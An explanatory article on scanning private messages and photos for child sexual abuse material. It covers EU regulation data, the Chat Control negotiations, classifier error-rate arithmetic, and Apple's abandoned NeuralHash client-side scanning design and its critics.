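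Missing information explains more of the unusable reports. Even a detector that is right every time can produce tips that are useless to the police, who also need to know who sent a picture, from where and why. NCMEC classed 51% of the reports it received in 2022 as "informational", because they contained too little to start an investigation or because the picture had gone viral and many people had already reported it.

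Pictures that minors take of themselves are harder to classify. osna.fm's *Expert Slams Alarming Rise in Child Sexual Exploitation* covers an April 2026 press conference on crime figures for 2025, when youth pornography cases rose by 19.9%. Claus, the federal abuse commissioner, said that in many cases where young people distributed such material, they had filmed themselves voluntarily. BMI, BKA and UBSKM add that many people who share these pictures do not realize it may be a crime.

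When one teenager sends an intimate picture to another, software that flags it is working as intended, and a reviewer will probably confirm the flag. Whether anyone has committed a crime depends on the country, because the EU regulation leaves the rules on consensual sexual activity among young people to national governments. The police either receive an intimate picture of a child who has done nothing illegal or have to treat the child as a suspect.

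The two sets of figures also cover different material. The tips to the BKA include public posts as well as private messages, and some come from user reports. In 2024, chat, messaging and email services accounted for 36% of NCMEC's reports about the EU, while social media and gaming platforms, including their built-in chats, accounted for 41%. The 48.3% therefore cannot be used as the false discovery rate of message scanning.

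German critics of scanning often treat the share of tips the BKA rejects as the software's error rate. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, called almost half the tips false reports that intrude on the intimate privacy of minors. That is fair from the point of view of a person whose harmless pictures reach the police, but it goes too far as a description of the software. The BKA's published figures don't give its reasons for rejecting tips, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 99,375 rejected tips involved a wrong match and how many involved a correct match with no crime behind it.

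No company reports how much abuse material its scan misses. The companies combined the results of all their tools, so accurate hash matching could mask an inaccurate classifier. Neither the companies nor the police count how many innocent people came under suspicion, which is the number that matters most to users.

### The Commission's verdict

The regulation required the European Commission to assess whether scanning was proportionate, meaning whether its benefit to children justified the intrusion into everyone's privacy. In November 2025, the Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer". It still found "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate" and asked lawmakers to avoid any gap in the legal framework.

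The Commission argued that abuse harms a child so seriously that it would be wrong to set a minimum number of rescued children for scanning to count as proportionate. It also pointed to the thousands of children identified and the millions of images and videos removed. But if the data are too poor to show whether a measure is proportionate, the lack of evidence that it is disproportionate proves little. Companies had not told the Commission whether they had carried out the data protection assessments that the regulation requires.

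The figures on children are weak too. Member states reported 22,473 identified children for 2024, but Germany accounted for 19,344 of them, and its total includes cases unrelated to the internet. The other countries reported about 3,100, and several of them also could not separate online from offline cases. Some children were certainly found through companies' reports, including six that Austria linked to NCMEC reports in 2024, but the Commission conceded that it could not calculate an EU total.

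The Commission wrote that human reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm automatically flagged material. Google's ratio supports this for known files. Yubo's 13% gives weaker support for grooming and new images, and LinkedIn's 44 rejected files out of 75 in 2021 are evidence against it, though the sample is tiny.

The 2026 regulation repeats the phrase about numbers and ratios of errors and still does not define it. However, it requires companies to use a standard form, and the Commission may split the required data into subcategories. The Commission could therefore ask for the number of scanned items, flags and confirmed flags for each tool, from which anyone could calculate precision and the false positive rate. The Commission's next assessment is due 18 months after the regulation took effect, in early 2028, shortly before it expires.

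### What happened when the law lapsed

Police and child protection groups expected the gap in 2026 to be harmful. On the day of Parliament's vote, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, warned of a serious drop in reports. Manaud reported in *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* that Europol processed 1.1 million NCMEC files for 24 countries in 2025. The BKA predicted a drastic decline, and the detectives' union BDK expected little to remain except user reports and material found in public content.

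The same legal gap had opened in early 2021, before the first interim regulation took effect, and ECPAT (2026), a child protection group, says that reports fell by 58%. EU reports then rose from about 556,000 in 2021 to 1.5 million in 2022, and the Commission attributes much of that rise to companies having scanned less during the gap.

Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, published figures from the interior ministry and the BKA in late June 2026. The BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day from NCMEC, compared with an average of about 560 in 2024. The BKA said that the numbers often fluctuate and that it could not yet establish a concrete link between the slight fall and the lapse.

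The evidence is too weak to support Meister's conclusion that the exception was never necessary, because scanning continued after the exception lapsed. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue, relying on their terms of service or on other EU law such as the Digital Services Act. Tips kept coming because these companies kept scanning, so the episode is little evidence of what would happen if they stopped. It also doesn't settle whether they were allowed to continue. According to the preamble to the July regulation, companies cannot rely on general data protection law to scan private messages without an exception or a national law.

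Encryption has had a more visible effect than the lapse. NCMEC's reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, while the exception was in force. NCMEC attributes part of the overall decline in its reports to services that moved to end-to-end encryption and stopped detecting.

The effect of the lapse on investigations is harder to see, because few authorities track the outcome of a tip even in normal years. In September 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD party, asked how many of the 106,353 relevant tips of 2024 had led to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction. The Commission had already found that it could not link convictions to companies' reports across the EU. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that they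 count convictions that stem from NCMEC reports. Sweden recorded 123 such convictions in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. It received 23,834 reports in 2024, but many cases from that year had probably not reached a final judgment.

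## The proposal to make EU services search for new abuse images and grooming

The exception that lets companies scan messages in the EU is temporary, until lawmakers agree on a permanent law. The European Commission proposed one on 11 May 2022, and critics soon named it "Chat Control". It would have required any service that received an order to scan for known abuse images and two targets that are harder to detect: abuse images that nobody has reviewed yet, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. No part of the proposal is law. In the negotiations, the member states have given up the general duty to scan, but many still want companies to be free to search for all three.

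### What the Commission proposed

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a note to ambassadors, describes the proposal's aim as obliging hosting and messaging services to detect, report and remove CSAM, and to detect and report grooming. A national authority that found a significant risk of abuse on a service could ask a court or an independent administrative body to issue a detection order, which would require the service to scan. An order could last up to 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming.

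Services would have sent their reports to a new EU Centre, which would have passed them on to the police. According to EDRi's *fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023), a critique by a network of digital rights groups, the Centre would have removed only "manifestly unfounded" reports before passing on the rest. Most mistaken flags that a company failed to catch would therefore have reached the police.

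Article 10(3)(d) required the technology to be "sufficiently reliable", meaning that it should limit the rate of errors "to the maximum extent possible". The proposal gave no numerical limit and applied the same standard to known images, new images and grooming. Wilde points out that the Commission did set stricter conditions and shorter orders for the more intrusive searches. None of those conditions or time limits depended on whether anyone could measure the error rate.

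### Where the negotiations stand

The three EU institutions disagree about whether services must scan, whose messages they may scan and what they may look for.

| | Must services scan private messages? | Whose messages? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Yes, if they receive an order | Everyone's on that service | Known images, new images, grooming |
| Parliament | Yes, if a judge orders it | Those of specific users under suspicion | Known images |
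| Council | No, but they may | Everyone's, if not end-to-end encrypted | Disputed among member states |

The Council adopted its position on 26 November 2025. It deleted the chapter on detection orders but told the Commission to assess within three years whether a duty to scan was necessary and feasible, and how accurate the technology was. Meister (2026) published leaked negotiating papers from May and June 2026 in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. They show that negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law. According to the papers, the Council's lawyers considered general scanning of private communications unlawful even when voluntary, but saw no problem with scanning public content.

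Parliament is closely divided over scanning for new material. Tsai (2025) quotes Patrick Breyer, a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, a blog post he has kept updating. Breyer writes that Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown photos and chat texts by one vote in March 2026. In July members voted 322 to 255 to limit scanning under the temporary rules to suspects identified by the judiciary, but the amendment fell short of the 361 votes it needed at that stage.

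The sixth round of talks between the institutions, on 29 September, produced a deal only on the tasks of the EU Centre. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, describes a new idea from that round called "search plans", in which a service would set out its technology and its safeguards against errors. German officials said beforehand that they did not know what the term meant. The Council worried that scanning only individual suspects would find less abuse material than voluntary scanning does now. Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, cites a Council note saying that the Irish presidency, which leads the talks for the member states, had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages.

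By late November the disagreement had narrowed but was no easier to resolve. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net, 2026) summarizes a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine member states wanted companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would allow searches for known and new images but not grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the presidency found Parliament's negotiators so unyielding that it considered bypassing them and approaching the leaders of the political groups.

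Even the agreement on encryption may not hold. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from the German bar association that the rules on voluntary scanning in a newer Irish text no longer expressly protect encrypted messages. The association thinks this could open the way to scanning on users' own devices before encryption. Reuter adds that negotiators were also discussing a combination of permanent voluntary scanning and broader detection orders, so a duty to scan could return in some form. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their mandate, and the institutions are due to finish negotiating on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary rules stay in force until 3 April 2028.

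### Why new material is harder to detect

In hash matching, people have already decided what each listed picture shows, and the software only has to detect whether a file is a copy of one. A tester can therefore resize or crop listed pictures and count how many the software still recognizes, then run the software on a large collection of other pictures and count the false matches.

To judge what a picture shows, a classifier learns from labeled examples which visual patterns tend to go with the label. Those patterns may have little to do with the legal definition, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. Wilde uses it to explain why the research classifiers in North Rhine-Westphalia flagged pictures of flowers. The classifiers' false positive rate of 5% to 7% comes from seized material and may not carry over to ordinary phones, where family photos of small children are common. If it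 did, a classifier that scanned a billion innocent pictures would flag 50 to 70 million of them.

Grooming is even harder to detect. The same words may be harmless between two sixteen-year-olds and criminal if one of them is really forty, and the software often doesn't have the users' true ages.

The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2023) similarly found that the technologies for detecting known material were accurate, but those for new material and grooming were "of substantially lower accuracy".

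A hash list, though, contains only abuse that someone has already found, and a new picture may show a child who is being abused now. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, objected to the Parliament study in *Study ‘risks decades of progress’ in fight against child sexual abuse online*. Javier Zarzalejos, Parliament's lead negotiator, also objected, and told the committee that legislators could not settle for doing little beyond known material. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, lists grooming reports from across the EU in which chat logs pointed to an adult who had already abused the child or lived close by. The list shows the harm a missed case can do, and why people who work with these children accept more false alarms than a privacy lawyer would. It does not show how many cases software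 found, because at least one of the reports began with a parent.

### The accuracy figures behind the proposal

An annex to the European Commission's assessment describes eight detection tools and gives an accuracy figure for three of them. In a later reply to the Parliament study, the Commission wrote that it had fully shared information about the tools' uses and accuracy rates.

| Tool | Target | Figure in the annex | What the figure leaves open |
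|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Known images | At most 1 false positive in 50 billion | Errors in the hash list or in review |
| Thorn's classifier | New images | 99.9% precision while finding 80% of CSAM | How common CSAM was in the test files |
| Microsoft's Project Artemis | Grooming | 88% "accuracy" | What "accuracy" means |

The Thorn figures come from bench tests on a prepared collection of files, so the precision depends on how common CSAM was in that collection. The figures imply a false positive rate of about 800 per million if half of the test files were CSAM, and about 8 per million if 1 in 100 were.

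If the classifier scanned a billion pictures on a service where CSAM is as common as in Microsoft's 2024 figures, about 2.7 per million, it would find 2,160 of the 2,700 real cases. With the first false positive rate, it would also flag about 800,000 innocent pictures, and its precision would fall from 99.9% to 0.3%. With the second, it would flag about 8,000, and its precision would be 21%. To keep 99.9% precision while still finding 80% of the real cases, it could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent picture in 460 million. Microsoft's figure includes known images, and new ones are presumably rarer, so precision in a search for new images would probably be lower still.

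Companies can do better than this by raising the threshold and accepting more misses. In 2024, only 13% of Yubo's flags for these harder targets led to no action by its moderators, though grooming may be more common on an app popular with teenagers than on an ordinary messaging service.

The grooming figure is the least informative because it is unclear what 88% accuracy means. If it means precision, 12 flags in 100 are wrong. If it means that the tool correctly classifies 88% of grooming conversations and 88% of innocent ones, then in a million conversations, 100 of them grooming, it would find 88 cases and flag about 120,000 innocent conversations. Microsoft's tool scored conversations so that companies could choose which ones to send to a reviewer, and 120,000 would be too many for any team to review.

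In response to worries about errors, the Commission argued that companies have a commercial reason to keep errors low, and that NCMEC or the police would soon notice if they didn't. Amazon's training-data scan casts doubt on the second point, because NCMEC didn't learn of the false reports until January 2026, although they were unusually hard to check without the files. The Commission also wrote that human review brings the error rate "close to zero".

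The annex mentions that some companies run a classifier for new images only on accounts where they have already found known ones. If 1 in 100 pictures in such an account is CSAM, a classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.08% of the rest has a precision of about 91%. The same classifier had a precision of 0.3% when it scanned everyone. Parliament wants to limit searches to suspects and to known images, which would rule out new-image detection on suspects' accounts, where a classifier's flags are most reliable. The member states that want the widest scope would allow new-image detection in scans of everyone, even though the flags are least reliable there.

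### A father's photos for the doctor

In August 2022, for example, Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times a false flag that got past human review. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's Android phone had copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them.

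Two days later Google closed his account. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photos and his phone number, because Google was also his phone company. He appealed, explaining about the doctor, but Google turned him down. Google also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his searches and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent that finding to Google, which still refused to restore the account and told the newspaper that it stood by its decision. Hill found a father in Houston to whom almost the same thing had happened.

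Hash matching would not have flagged Mark, because his photos were new and not on any list of known abuse images. The photos did show a child's genitals, so the classifier had not misidentified them, but they were innocent because of why he took them. Google has people check such flags, and that check failed too, presumably because the reviewer was judging the same images that the software had analysed. A police officer was the first person to weigh the circumstances and act on them.

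Mark's photos would also count as a correct detection if Google calculated an error ratio for its classifiers the way it does for hash matching in the EU. According to Hill, NCMEC's 2021 total of more than 4,260 potential new child victims included both fathers' sons.

In 2023 the New York Times reported on an Australian mother who lost her Google account after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bare bottom to YouTube. Google restored the account under a new appeals process. In July 2025 the BBC reported on men whom Instagram, owned by Meta, had wrongly accused of child sexual exploitation and banned. Meta reinstated them after the BBC took up their cases but did not explain the mistakes, so it is unclear whether a classifier was responsible. Cases like these become known when the accused person is willing to talk to a journalist about a humiliating subject, so they can't show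 how often such errors happen.

### Can anyone measure the errors beforehand?

Wilde criticizes Recital 28, an explanatory passage in the proposal that expected regular checks of false positive and false negative rates on representative samples of data. She argues that no representative sample of new material can exist, so nobody can establish an error rate for it in advance, and that better models will not help. She cites 1953 work by the statistician I. J. Good, based on ideas of Alan Turing, on estimating unseen species. A biologist can use a sample of animals to estimate roughly how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet seen, but not to identify those species. Even that estimate assumes that the population stays the same, whereas offenders change their behavior to avoid detection.

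Her claim is too strong as stated. "Never identified" describes a file's history, not its appearance, and a trained reviewer who opens a new abuse image will usually recognize it. If reviewers looked at a random sample of everything on a service, they would also get a representative sample of its unknown material. The obstacles are the size of the sample needed and the harm to people's privacy.

A company can easily measure precision. If experts review 1,000 randomly chosen flags and confirm 100, precision is about 10%, give or take two percentage points. Because nearly everything on a service is innocent, the false positive rate is roughly the total number of wrong flags divided by the number of items scanned. A developer can also estimate this rate before launch by running the classifier on a large collection of innocent pictures. If it flags none of them, the true rate is below 3 divided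 by the number of pictures, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million therefore takes 3 million pictures, and showing that it is below the 1 in 460 million that Thorn's classifier would need in the example above takes about 1.4 billion.

Reviewing a sample of flagged images can't show how many the classifier missed, because the missed images were never flagged. At 2.7 real cases per million, reviewers would have to look at about 37 million randomly chosen private pictures to find 100 real ones, which would be enough to estimate the share the classifier catches to within about 8 percentage points. At one picture a second, this would take more than 10,000 hours, which a large company could afford. But almost all of those pictures would belong to innocent people, and the system's defenders promise that nobody looks at innocent people's pictures.

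Other methods take less work but give only a partial estimate of how many images the classifier misses. Reviewers could concentrate on items that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. They would still miss the images with very low scores, which are the ones least like the classifier's training data. Companies could also test the classifier on new images found in other ways, such as through user reports or on seized drives, though the images that nobody found may be different.

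Expert review is also an imperfect way to measure precision. Experts who saw only Mark's photos might well have confirmed them as abuse images, which would have made the measured precision too high. In suspected grooming cases, a reviewer must guess someone's age and intentions from a transcript.

A regulator could know how many innocent people a search for new images flags, and roughly how often a flag is right, but could estimate only loosely how much abuse the search misses. Wilde is right that most of this knowledge comes after scanning has begun. A silent trial, in which the classifier runs on live messages and nobody acts on its flags, would still scan everybody's messages.

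Her remedy doesn't depend on the stronger claim. She would set separate rules for known and new material. For known material, companies would measure performance on unfiltered traffic and publish the results at regular intervals. For new material, an authority could issue an order only after registering a plan that states how flags will be checked, who will decide whether they are right, what baseline they will use and on what schedule. The sampling described above could form such a plan, and the loss of privacy from checking for misses would then be public before anyone approved the scan.

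### The scientists' letters and the reply

Security researchers have opposed the proposal in a series of open letters. In July 2023, they warned that scanning the messages of a single provider in the EU would produce "millions of errors every day", and that the only way to reduce errors to an acceptable level was to scan where there was prior suspicion. The latest letter went to EU negotiators before the December talks. The Brussels Times reported 594 signatories on 1 December (*Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026), and Alvy reported more than 650 a day later (*Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, 2026). The signatories argue that the technologies for detecting CSAM and grooming are unreliable, and they expect "millions of false alarms".

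The most detailed answer to the 2023 letter is the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*. The Centre runs Canada's tipline for online child abuse, as well as software that looks for known abuse images on the web and sends removal notices. Its director of IT argued that the scientists never specified how many errors would be acceptable, and that if they meant zero, airport scanners and speed cameras would fail the same standard. The director also argued that the scientists gave no source for their claim of millions of errors, and that critics had said the same about PhotoDNA years earlier, yet "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

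The complaint that the scientists' estimate lacks a source is fair, but the estimate is easy to reconstruct. If an app carries 2 billion items a day, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 2 million of them daily. PhotoDNA, which uses hash matching, has a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion and would wrongly flag one item every 25 days. The scientists' estimate is therefore plausible for classifiers but far too high for well-run hash matching, which is where most of the Centre's experience lies.

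The Centre's own web searches also carry much lower stakes. When its software wrongly matches a picture on a public website, the worst result is an unjustified removal notice, and nobody loses a private account or is reported to the police. The Centre's only evidence on new images is that Google's classifier processes millions of pictures a year, which shows that companies find it useful but not how often it is wrong.

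Events since 2023 have weakened the reply even for known material. Amazon's scan used hash matching, and 99.6% of its flags were false because the company chose a loose threshold. PhotoDNA's record depended on a strict setting and a carefully checked list, so a law that only required "hash matching" would not guarantee the same results. But in private messages, the evidence mostly supports the Centre. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 hash matches in the EU in 2024. If the scientists' letters mean that detection of known images is as unreliable as detection of new ones, their argument is weak.

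Defenders of the wider search rely on human review. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child protection groups, writes that the software only looks for signs of abuse and doesn't understand messages, and that people check flagged unknown images before anything happens. Careful reviewers do remove most wrong flags when there are few to check. But at 2 million flags a day, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each and worked eight hours would get through 2,880, so the company would need about 700 reviewers working every day for that one app. They would spend nearly all their time on innocent people's private pictures and messages, and they would confirm some photos like Mark's.

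## Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

A company can spare its reviewers most false flags by waiting until an account has several matches, and Apple built its August 2021 plan around this idea. iPhones would have compared photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and nobody at Apple could have looked at a match until the account had about 30. No law required the plan, and Apple dropped it in December 2022 without ever using it. Unlike most companies, Apple published how it chose its threshold. The plan also started a lasting argument about client-side scanning, which means scanning content on the user's device before it is encrypted or uploaded.

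### How the design worked

Apple (2021) described the plan in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. The scan would have covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so users could have avoided it by turning off iCloud Photos.

1. Apple builds the list from hashes that at least two child safety organizations, under different governments, have each supplied. It discards the rest, so no single government can add a picture.
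2. Apple encrypts the list and ships it inside the operating system, in the same form to every user in the world.
3. The phone computes a perceptual hash of each photo with NeuralHash, a neural network that Apple did not train on abuse images.
4. The phone compares the fingerprint with the encrypted list without being able to tell whether it matched. It puts the hidden result and a small copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
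5. Apple's servers can open an account's vouchers only if the number of matches exceeds the threshold, and then only the vouchers that matched.
6. A second, independent hash checks the opened pictures. If it agrees, an Apple employee looks at them and, on confirming abuse images, disables the account and reports it to NCMEC.

Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains the cryptography behind step 5. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the others. Apple's version reveals the shared items only when their number exceeds a threshold. Roughly, each match gives the server one piece of a key, and the server can't work out the key until it has enough pieces. A straight line takes two points to draw, so one point isn't enough to find where it crosses the axis. Apple's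 scheme uses a curve that takes about 30 points to draw, and the key is where the curve crosses the axis. Phones also send some fake vouchers so that Apple can't count an account's matches below the threshold.

### From one photo to one account

Apple tested NeuralHash against NCMEC's list on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and found 3 false matches. It found none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. For its calculations, Apple assumed one false match per million photos, about 33 times the measured rate. It then set a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, quotes a public Q&A in which Apple gave the one in a trillion as a yearly figure.

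Suppose that an innocent person uploads n photos a year and that each has a chance f of a false match. The expected number of false matches is λ = n × f. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least T false matches is very close to

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(T−1)/(T−1)!)

With 100,000 photos and Apple's assumed rate, λ is 0.1. The table shows what different thresholds would then do to a billion innocent accounts.

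| Matches needed | Chance that an innocent account gets there in a year | Innocent accounts flagged per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 95 million |
| 2 | 0.47% | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 0.015% | 155,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million | 77 |
| 8 | 1 in 4.4 trillion | 0.0002 |
| 30 | About 3 in 10⁶³ | Effectively none |

The software makes the same number of mistakes about photos in every row. Only the number of people who suffer for them changes.

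A threshold of 8 would meet Apple's target for this account. Apple chose 30 because it assumed every library was larger than the largest real one. Under its assumptions, a threshold of 30 keeps the risk below one in a trillion for anyone with fewer than about 5.7 million photos. The margin also protects against underestimating the error rate. For someone with 100,000 photos, the true rate could be more than 50 times the assumed one and the threshold would still meet the target.

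That margin matters because the tests left the true rate of false matches uncertain. Finding none in 500,000 pornographic pictures is compatible with a rate of up to about 6 per million, six times the rate Apple assumed. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million photos showed, and that NeuralHash might perform differently on different kinds of picture. Educated Guesswork, the blog of the security engineer Eric Rescorla, found that the threshold gave reasonable protection against accidental false matches but not against deliberately created ones.

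### Why errors would not be independent

The calculation assumes independent errors, but a scanner that is wrong about one photo tends to be wrong about similar ones. In an extreme case, someone's 100,000 photos might come in bursts of 30 nearly identical shots, where either all the shots in a burst match or none do. The expected number of false matches is still 0.1, but there are now only about 3,300 independent chances of a mistake, and each mistake produces 30 matches. The chance of reaching the threshold rises from 3 in 10⁶³ to about 1 in 300.

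Real bursts of photos would produce fewer false matches, because small differences between shots often change the hash. An account's risk of being wrongly flagged still depends much more on how errors cluster than on whether the error rate is one in a million or three in 100 million, and Apple published no measurements of clustering.

False matches are also correlated across accounts, because many people save the same popular pictures. If one of these pictures happened to match the list, millions of accounts would gain a match on the same day. A single picture would not bring anyone near the 30-match threshold, but people also save whole sets of pictures, such as wallpapers, and several pictures in a set could match.

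How often NeuralHash gives different images the same hash also depends on what the images show. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, ran it on 202,599 portraits of celebrities and found 12 cases in which visibly different portraits had exactly the same hash, the first after about 70,000 images. An ideal hash of the same length would need about 280 trillion images to produce one. They found none in an equally large set of pictures without people. Apple reproduced the results.

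These matches allow only a rough worst-case estimate of how often photos would match a list of abuse images, because they are between portraits in one collection. Twelve matches among some 20 billion pairs is about 1 in 1.7 billion. If the list held a million pictures as similar to one another as these portraits, an innocent portrait would match about 1 time in 1,700, and a person with 100,000 portraits would have about 60 false matches. Real lists and photo libraries are far more varied, and Apple's test found far fewer errors, though the rate could be higher than its average for people who mostly photograph faces.

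Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that large-scale use of NeuralHash would probably flag a substantial number of innocent users. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tested individual pictures and Apple's target was for whole accounts. They acknowledge that the threshold and human review could greatly reduce the errors. Their results may matter more for PhotoDNA, which companies use today, often without any account threshold. With PhotoDNA, they found one false match among the same portraits at a strict setting and 32 at a slightly looser one. Even the strict result, about one error in 20 billion comparisons, makes the usual figure of 1 in 50 billion hard to accept for photos of faces.

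False matches are not independent in a deliberate attack, since the attacker can send someone as many as the threshold requires. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had made unrelated pictures that shared a NeuralHash. Apple planned to guard against this with the second hash, kept secret on its servers, and the reviewer, who would see that the pictures were harmless.

### What the threshold costs

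A threshold of 30 matches protects innocent people, but it also protects offenders with fewer images. Apple would not have learned that an account with 20 known abuse images had any.

Amazon's reports from its photo storage service give an idea of how many accounts Apple's threshold would have missed. The 3,069 accounts Amazon reported in 2025 had an average of seven images each, so at most 714 of them could have had 30 or more, and at least three quarters would have stayed below the threshold. Some accounts may have held more known images than Amazon reported, and Apple's customers may differ from Amazon's, but the threshold would probably still have missed a large share of accounts.

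NeuralHash also misses copies. In the Leuven tests, about 65% of the portraits that should have shared a hash with a near-identical picture did not. If NeuralHash recognized only 35% of the listed pictures on a phone, an offender would have to store about 85 of them before Apple could expect 30 matches. The real rate is probably higher, because some of the test pairs were separate photos in very similar poses and the researchers counted only exact matches.

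Counting pictures is also a poor way to find the most dangerous people. A parent who photographs his own abuse of a child has new images, which would never count towards the 30. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that a threshold high enough to keep the number of alarms manageable will miss most of the serious cases. Apple could have reached more offenders by lowering the threshold to 8, and it reserved the right to change the number after measuring errors in real use. But with a threshold of 8, a single burst of similar photos could more easily trigger a review of an innocent person's account.

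### Objections that would survive a perfect scanner

*Bugs in our Pockets*, whose 14 authors include Ronald Rivest and Whitfield Diffie, two of the inventors of modern cryptography, praises Apple for publishing its design. Its main objection is that Apple, or a government with power over it, could use the same software for other purposes. The list of images to scan for must be secret, because publishing abuse images is illegal, so users can't check what their phones are looking for. A government that wanted to find dissidents would only need to have pictures of protest leaders added to the list.

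Apple had tried to prevent this by requiring two countries to supply each hash, promising to refuse any request to add other material, and offering auditors proof that the list on every phone was the same and came only from the child safety organizations. Abelson and colleagues replied that Apple could drop its own rules, and that two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same pictures. They noted that Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centers run by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app in Russia. They also cited Green Dam, which China ordered onto new computers in 2009 as a pornography filter but which also searched for "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) also criticized the lack of accountability,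 but proposed that better cryptography could supply some of it.

A company that scans on its own servers can also change its list in secret. Abelson and colleagues treat phones differently because a server holds only what people upload, while a phone also holds everything else. Apple limited its scan to photos bound for iCloud, but a software update could have removed that limit.

The best-known defence came from two senior technical officials at British intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, who stressed that they were not stating government policy. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, found "no reason" why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. They answered three objections:

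- **False matches made on purpose.** Several independent checks come before any report to the police, so a harmless picture would not get that far.
- **A secret list.** Child protection groups around the world could agree on one list, with cryptographic proof that it contains only abuse images, which outsiders could audit in private.
- **Offenders who disable the scanner.** This is a real problem when offenders exchange pictures with each other. It matters much less for grooming, because a child who is the target has little reason to disable the protection.

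The second answer is the most important, but it only partly succeeds. It would let auditors establish what is currently on the list, which nobody can do with most scanning systems now, but it could not stop a government from passing a law that changes the list. Levy and Robinson concede that the legal and policy problems are probably harder than the technical ones, but think they can be solved.

The objections divide according to whether better software would remove them.

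| Objection | Would it remain if the scanner made no errors? |
|---|---|
| Innocent photos match by chance | No |
| Somebody sends a person harmless pictures that match | No |
| Offenders alter pictures so that they no longer match | No |
| Somebody plants real abuse images on a person's phone | Yes |
| Offenders disable the scanner or use other devices | Yes |
| A government has other material added to the list | Yes |
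| The scanning software gives hackers a new way into phones | Yes |
| The scan searches everyone without a warrant or suspicion | Yes |

A more accurate scanner would make the worry about the list worse, because if a banned leaflet were on the list, the scanner would find it as reliably as an abuse image. Apple could therefore have been right about its one-in-a-trillion figure without answering its critics. However, someone who trusts the list and accepts searches of people who are not under suspicion has good reason to prefer Apple's design to ordinary server scanning, in which a company can read every photo and may act on a single match.

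### Withdrawal and lawsuits

Apple delayed the launch after researchers published attacks on NeuralHash, then abandoned the plan in December 2022. It later told a court that it dropped the plan to avoid risks to users' security and privacy, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026). Apple also introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which prevents it from scanning them on its servers. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

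Apple still analyzes pictures on children's phones. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* describes software that blurs nude images and warns the child before they open or send one. The 2021 version could also notify the parents of children under 13, but the current one notifies nobody, and no result leaves the phone. The software uses a classifier and has no account threshold, which is tolerable because a false positive gives the child an unnecessary warning but never leads to a report.

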